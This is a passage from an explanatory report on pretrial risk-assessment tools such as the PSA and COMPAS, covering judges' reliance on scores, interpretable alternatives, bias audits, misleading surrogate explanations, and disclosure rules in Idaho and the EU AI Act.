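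The report in the mid-Atlantic city comes closest to a full explanation. It lists every factor in the formula, and judges received training in the scoring and could work out the detailed totals themselves. But it also prints the defendant's race and gender, which the formula doesn't use. A judge reading quickly could think these affected the score, or could weigh them separately, as the survey suggests some judges do. Pretrial officers can also note aggravating circumstances, and in about 8% of cases they recommended overriding the tool, nearly always in favour of detention.

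Researchers did not compare one explanation with another in any of these courts. The PSA trials either gave judges the scores, factors and recommendation together or withheld all three, so they cannot separate the effect of the factors from that of the recommendation. Albright came closest by isolating the effect of the recommendation, but a recommendation is an instruction, not an explanation of how the tool works. Yacoby and colleagues showed judges explanations of PSA recommendations but did not measure decisions about real defendants.

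A direct test would keep the score and recommendation the same and randomly vary only the reasons printed beside them. A court could not reasonably agree to mislead its judges about real defendants, but it could compare two honest formats, such as a list of factors and a statement of what would change the score. This would show whether explanations affect bail decisions at all. Experiments with hypothetical cases could then test how misleading explanations affect judges.

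### What detention does to defendants

The trials' results for bail orders do not directly measure days in jail. Not everyone given cash bail is jailed, and some people stay in custody after a judge orders their release. In Utah, for example, this might happen because of other charges or an immigration hold.

Defendants whom judges detain differ from those they release, so simply comparing their later lives would be misleading. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang accounted for this in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018) by using the largely random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. They found that detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson also found that detention increased guilty pleas. Detention also reduced later employment in the formal economy, according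 to Dobbie, Goldin and Yang.

Pretrial detention had no net effect on later crime. It prevents people from committing crimes in the community while they are in jail, but appears to increase their offending afterwards by enough to cancel that benefit. These estimates apply to defendants whom some judges would detain and others would release. A risk score is most likely to change the decision in these cases, so the estimates are a reasonable guide to how much a bad score could harm someone.

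Even a correct prediction that someone will be arrested again does not show that detention or cash bail would help. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups: those who would be arrested with or without cash bail, those who would not be arrested in either case, those who would be arrested only without it, and those who would be arrested only with it. A conventional risk score predicts only what would happen without cash bail, so it cannot separate people whose arrest bail would prevent from people who would be arrested either way.

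Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah therefore depends partly on values. Judges who saw the PSA imposed less cash bail, so Imai and colleagues found a stronger case for showing it when they treated cash bail as more harmful.

### How reliance changes the number of people wrongly detained

The following example uses invented numbers to show how adoption and reliance combine. It counts a detention as wrongful if the person would have attended every hearing and avoided arrest. The assumptions are:

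- A county has 10,000 defendants a year, of whom 8,000 would succeed on release.
- Without a score, judges would detain 10% of these 8,000 people, or 800. They would be equally likely to detain those whom a tool labels risky and those whom it does not.
- A sound tool wrongly labels 500 of the 8,000 risky. A bad tool wrongly labels 1,000 of them risky.
- In a share f of cases, the judge does whatever the label implies. In the rest, the judge decides as if there were no score.

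If W is the number of people whom the tool wrongly labels risky, then:

wrongful detentions = (1 − f) × 800 + f × W

| Share of cases in which judges follow the label (f) | Sound tool | Bad tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 10% | 770 | 820 | 50 |
| 20% | 740 | 840 | 100 |
| 50% | 650 | 900 | 250 |
| 100% | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The last column shows the harm done by an explanation that persuades the county to adopt the bad tool instead of the sound one. This harm is always 500 × f, so judges who rarely follow scores limit the damage from a bad tool, though they also give up most of the benefit of a good one.

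The two PSA trials give a rough idea of realistic values for f. If cash bail is used as a proxy for detention, the Dane County figures correspond to an f of about 15% when the PSA recommended cash bail and 23% when it recommended a signature bond. The Utah figures correspond to about 10% when the PSA recommended release and zero otherwise. These values are imprecise and come from a tool with a public formula, but they suggest that the difference between the two tools would be closer to 100 people a year than to 500.

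Suppose the county already has the bad tool, and a persuasive explanation raises f from 20% to 50%. Total wrongful detentions rise only from 840 to 900, but among the 1,000 people the tool wrongly labels risky, they rise from 280 to 550. Among the other 7,000, they fall from 560 to 350. If the tool uses race as the model in the bail study did, many of those 1,000 could be mislabeled because they are Black, and a court that tracked only the total would miss most of the increase in their detentions.

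With the sound tool, the same explanation would have reduced wrongful detentions from 740 to 650. So an explanation that makes judges follow a score more often can help or harm defendants, depending on whether the tool is sound, and judges may be unable to tell which kind their county bought.

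## Ways to check a risk tool and rules on disclosure

Judges who cannot tell a sound tool from a bad one depend on someone else to check it. A county can choose a tool simple enough to read, test how a tool scores real and altered case files, or demand better explanations. Legislators can also require vendors to disclose how their tools work. Reading the formula and testing the tool protect best against a surrogate model that hides a tool's use of race, because neither relies on the surrogate. Better explanations help mainly when the people who write them have no stake in the result. Few legal rules clearly require an explanation to be true.

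### Replacing the black box with a readable model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argued that courts should use interpretable models rather than explain black-box ones. An explanation completely faithful to the model would be the model itself, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere.

The usual reply is that complex models predict better. Rudin answers that with records made up of meaningful features, such as ages and convictions, there is often no significant difference. Her main example is a short list of rules that a program called CORELS found in the Broward County data:

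- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, these rules make both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS does on the same data. Daniel, the invented 21-year-old, has one conviction and one pending charge. The rules predict no arrest if only the conviction counts as a prior offence, but an arrest if the pending charge counts too. His lawyer can see that the prediction depends on this definition and can argue about it in court.

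Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, needed even less information. Their two-feature formula predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) identifies the features as age and number of prior convictions. Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people recruited online to judge 50 short descriptions of defendants each, and these people were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but found that algorithms beat people on other datasets. The result about laypeople therefore doesn't generalise well, though this doesn't affect the comparison between the two-feature formula and COMPAS.

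An accuracy of 65% is easy to match because it isn't very high. Nearly half of the defendants in ProPublica's data had a new arrest, so a rule that predicted no arrest for anyone would have been right roughly 54% of the time. The Broward results suggest that COMPAS gained little accuracy from being secret, but they don't rule out that a complex model could do better.

In Catalonia, too, a readable points formula predicted reoffending about as well as a complex model. An outside audit had recommended replacing the prison tool RisCanvi with CatBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. Singh and Castillo compared CatBoost with the points formula on people released in 2019. The formula scored 70.0% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for reoffenders and the accuracy for everyone else. CatBoost scored 70.7% and RisCanvi 55.3%. All of these studies measured how well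 tools predict reoffending over two to five years, so they are only indirect evidence about missed hearings and arrests before trial.

Shorter tools also give staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. Rudin calculates that if staff get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires, which have 130 or more items, will contain a mistake. The exact figure for 130 items is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. That figure overstates the risk to any one score, because most items aren't used to calculate it. At the same error rate, the chance of a mistake is 23% for the violent recidivism score, which uses at most 26 items, and 9% for the PSA's nine factors.

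Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, and the weaker one would make vendors report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Vendors have little reason to try hard to build a good alternative, so under either rule someone independent would have to build or check it. A company also cannot easily charge for each use of a model that is four lines of text. Rudin suggests one-off payments and charitable funding, which is roughly how the PSA came about.

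### What a readable formula leaves open

With a readable formula, analysts don't need a surrogate, so they can't choose a misleading one, by accident or on purpose. People can still misread the formula, and its features can still act as proxies for race. Rudin writes that age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets she and her colleagues have used. The CORELS rules don't include race, but nobody can tell from reading them how many Black and white defendants each rule would apply to.

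The first rule explicitly mentions sex. A county that objects can ask for a version without it, and Rudin lists gender as optional. She argues that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model, and she is plainly right about features that the model names, such as sex. Readers need outside knowledge to recognize proxies, though, as the loan experiment showed.

A readable formula can also have unequal error rates across demographic groups. Singh and Castillo measured false alarms among the prisoners whose records they had used to build their first readable formula. The largest gap between any two groups was 30 points for that formula and 18 for CatBoost. Among prisoners released in 2019, the gap was 2.5 points for the readable formula and 11 for CatBoost. Nobody could have predicted these figures by reading the formula, and the change between the two sets of prisoners is a good reason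 to measure more than once.

### Testing what a tool does

An auditor can find out how a tool treats people without understanding how it works. Three tests are common, and each needs a different kind of access.

| Test | Access needed | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare error rates by group | Each person's score, race and later outcome | Unequal errors, whatever their cause | Use of race that leaves error rates equal |
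| Change one feature and rerun | The working model, and files to run through it | Direct use of race | Proxies for race |
| Validate on local data | Local scores and outcomes | A tool that predicts poorly in this county | Unequal errors, unless the study separates the groups |

Changing only the defendant's race would have immediately revealed the bias in the bail study's model, which gave different predictions for the Black and white versions of Daniel. The auditor should run this test on every available file, not just a handful, because race may decide very few predictions, as in the model that Dodge and colleagues built.

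A vendor could cheat by supplying a less biased model for the test than the one used in court, so the auditor can check that the supplied model reproduces scores judges have already received. A vendor could also design the model to detect artificial records and score them without bias, which is how Slack and colleagues fooled explanation software. This is harder to do here because the test changes only the defendant's race, and the altered file usually still looks like a real person's.

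### A disparity that the list of features does not show

Suppose a county publishes its whole tool, a single rule that classifies defendants with two or more prior arrests as risky and everyone else as not risky. Police patrol the neighbourhoods of group 1 more heavily and make more arrests there for minor violations. An auditor examines 1,000 released defendants from each of two groups and finds that 200 in each group missed a hearing.

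| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled risky | 440 | 280 |
| Labelled risky and missed a hearing | 120 | 120 |
| Labelled risky but attended every hearing | 320 | 160 |
| False alarms, among people who attended | 320 of 800 (40%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Missed a hearing, among people labelled risky | 27% | 43% |

People in group 1 who attend every hearing are twice as likely to get the label as those in group 2 who do. The label is also less reliable for group 1, so the tool fails both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's. The two groups miss hearings equally often, so unequal failure rates cannot explain these differences, although they could for COMPAS.

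The published rule is true and complete but doesn't show this. Rerunning the tool with a different race wouldn't show it either, because race is not an input. The outcome test doesn't identify the cause, so the county would have to work out that minor arrests were responsible, try an alternative, such as counting only convictions, and repeat the test.

The test also misses more people as judges rely more on the tool, because an auditor can only count outcomes for people who were released. If judges had detained a random half of everyone labelled risky, 160 of the 320 false alarms in group 1 would have been in jail and left out of the count. The measured rate would have been 160 out of 640, or 25%, instead of 40%. For group 2 it would have been 11% instead of 20%. Records from before the county adopted the tool avoid some of this distortion, although judges detained people then too.

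Small counties also have too few cases to measure the gap precisely. The 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 4 points with 800 people per group who attended every hearing, but about 18 points with 50 per group. With the smaller groups, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40 points. Such a county would do better to pool its records with similar neighbours, although the validation would then be less local.

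### Improving the explanation

Some counties may have only an explanation with which to check a risk tool. One improvement is to let users ask how the model treats particular groups, as the six law students did in the bail study's interactive test. Another is to publish what each feature correlates with, although in the loan experiment this mostly undid harm that the explanations had caused.

A third improvement is to take the choice of explanation away from the vendor. An independent analyst could fix the method, settings and comparison data before seeing any results, so that nobody could run the software repeatedly and keep the most flattering answer. This would prevent cherry-picking, but a surrogate model could still leave race out without anyone intending it.

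Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that an analyst search all surrogates above a chosen fidelity and report the smallest and largest gaps between groups, instead of presenting a single surrogate. If a model labels 30 percentage points more of one group risky, and the groups are of equal size, the limit described earlier means that surrogates with 90% fidelity could show gaps anywhere from 10 to 50 points. A county that saw this range would know that a single surrogate showing a 10-point gap proved very little. However, computing the range requires the model's outputs, and anyone who has those and the defendants' races can measure the real gap directly.

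Researchers are also trying to make explanation software harder to fool. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), for example, combined two existing methods in *SHLIME*.

### When the provider and the recipient are opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, doubt that any such repair can work where it matters most. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. They count bail and sentencing among the adversarial ones. Their argument, which mainly concerns explanations of single decisions, runs as follows:

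1. A provider who expects a challenge has an incentive to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest.
2. A complicated model has no unique true reason for an output. Every explanation method has to decide what to measure, and reasonable methods disagree.
3. The provider therefore has a wide choice of method, settings, comparison data and even model, since many equally accurate models produce different explanations.
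4. The recipient cannot show that the chosen explanation is incorrect, because there is no correct one to compare it with.
5. To check even that an explanation is consistent with the model, an examiner must be able to run the model. An examiner who can do that should test the model directly and ignore the explanation.

The researchers support the third step with small demonstrations. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of black box had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Each would be a true statement of the form "you would have got the loan if...", and a bank could pick whichever was least awkward. On medical data, two models whose predictions matched 94% of the time gave different explanations even for a patient for whom their predictions were the same. In an artificial example, comparing a person with the whole population instead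 of with their own group moved almost all the credit for the prediction from one feature to another.

The second step is too strong if it covers every question a defendant might ask. Whether Daniel's label would change if he were white has one correct answer, so an explanation can be wrong about it. But there is no single answer to how much his race "contributed" compared with his missed hearing. A court that wants contestable explanations should therefore ask for testable statements, such as "no change of race alone would alter this rating". The last step still applies, because someone has to be able to run the test.

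Interests also differ from one relationship to another. A pretrial agency and a judge mostly want the same thing from a report, while a vendor and a county want different things. But the vendor may hope to renew the contract, and Bordt and colleagues accept that a long relationship gives a provider some reason to be truthful if the other side can check what it says. Daniel is in the weakest position because he will probably deal with the tool only once and cannot check anything.

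If the argument is right, a court can either test a black box or not use one. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research on how well such models work when the parties have opposing interests. A vendor who could choose among many equally accurate readable formulas, as in Singh and Castillo's study, might pick the one with the most innocent-looking features.

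### Idaho's disclosure law

Testing a risk tool requires access to it, and Idaho provides the clearest legal right to that access in the United States. As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned pretrial risk algorithms until formal testing had shown them to be "free of bias", meaning that they predicted successfully at the same rate for people inside and outside protected classes and had balanced error rates.

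The earlier version of the Idaho bill did not specify which success and error rates it meant. If it combined ProPublica's standard with Northpointe's, almost no tool could pass where the groups have different arrest rates. The version the Idaho Legislature passed has no bias test. *State Laws on RATs*, an online overview, still describes the earlier version.

The law that took effect on 1 July 2019 has three main provisions:

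- Everything the builder used to build or validate the tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing, along with continuing records of how courts use it.
- A party to a criminal case in which the court considered a score may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score.
- Builders and users may not invoke trade secrecy to block the discovery of the tool's development and validation materials, in criminal or civil cases.

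EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes Idaho's law as the first state law of its kind and credits it with promoting explainability, but the law contains no duty to explain anything. This may help a defendant like Daniel, because a surrogate model cannot satisfy a right to the calculations that produced his score. His lawyer could see exactly how many points a wrongly recorded hearing added if the tool used a points formula, but for a complex machine-learning model she might receive thousands of pages of numbers and need an expert to make use of them.

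The law also doesn't require anyone to carry out the tests it permits. The imaginary county that counts prior arrests would comply by publishing its rule and records. It would probably have failed under the original bill, because its tool is correct for 60% of people in group 1 and 76% in group 2.

The Idaho Supreme Court added a duty to test in November 2024, in *In re: Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools*. Since January 2025, Idaho courts may consider only the two tools it has approved, the PSA and the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment. To keep using them, courts must have them validated locally within five years and every five years after that. The order doesn't specify what a validation study has to measure, so a study of the imaginary county could report an overall accuracy of 68% without mentioning that innocent people in one group were twice as likely to get the label.

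### Trade secrets in other courts

Few defendants elsewhere have a similar right. Carlson (*Iowa Law Review*, vol. 103) argues that private companies providing a public service should meet the same transparency standards as public bodies, because trade secrecy prevents defendants from checking their scores. CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017) attributes the problem to trade secret law itself, which has no way to weigh a company's interest against social harm.

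Wisconsin responded to Loomis's case with a warning to the reader that the formula is secret, but left the formula undisclosed. As a middle course, a judge could let the defence and its expert examine the formula on condition that they keep it confidential. This would protect the company's business and would have let Loomis find out what role gender played in his score. But his lawyer couldn't tell the next defendant's lawyer what she had learned, and researchers would still have no access. Idaho's approach gives up more of the company's secrecy, but it spares each defendant from having to fight for access separately.

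### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers the same problems, though it does not bind American courts. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists individual crime prediction among nine prohibited practices, and this ban has applied since February 2025. However, Article 5 bans predictions that someone will commit an offence only if they rest solely on profiling or on personality traits, and it exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A forecast that someone will forget a court date may not count as a crime prediction.

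Tools outside the ban can still count as high-risk, and Singh and Castillo note that the Act puts recidivism risk assessment in this category. Article 13 will require providers to make such tools transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who understand the system's limits, know about the tendency to over-rely on it, and can override it. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the American judges they studied did no better than random when they overrode a tool, which suggests that this safeguard may help only modestly.

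Under the amended *Article 113*, these requirements will apply to this kind of high-risk system from 2 December 2027. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready in time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments as more cosmetic than real. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the delay has only provided more time.

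Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. It is unclear when this right takes effect. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not include Article 86. But the right covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a defendant who invoked the right would probably have to argue about whether it had any practical effect.

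The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A deliberately false account would surely fail this standard. It is harder to say whether a surrogate that matched the model in 98% of cases would fail, particularly if the court had received it from the vendor and believed it. Rudin raised the same doubt about the EU's older data protection law, which left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that this law mentions "an explanation" only in a non-binding recital about decisions made entirely by machine.

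The 2026 amendments also affect who can test for bias. Comparing error rates by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. The new Article 4a, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, they must not let other parties access the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Read literally, these conditions leave the test to the organisation with the most to lose from a bad result and make it difficult for an outsider to repeat.

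The table compares the rules by what would happen if someone offered a surrogate that left out race.

| Rule | What it requires | Would the surrogate be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's warning | Five cautions about COMPAS | The rule requires no explanation |
| Idaho's 2019 law | Development records and the defendant's own calculations | No |
| Idaho's 2024 order | An approved tool and local validation | The rule requires no explanation |
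| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027) | Output that users can interpret | Unclear |
| AI Act, Article 86 (date disputable) | A "clear and meaningful" explanation | Unclear, unless it is knowingly false |
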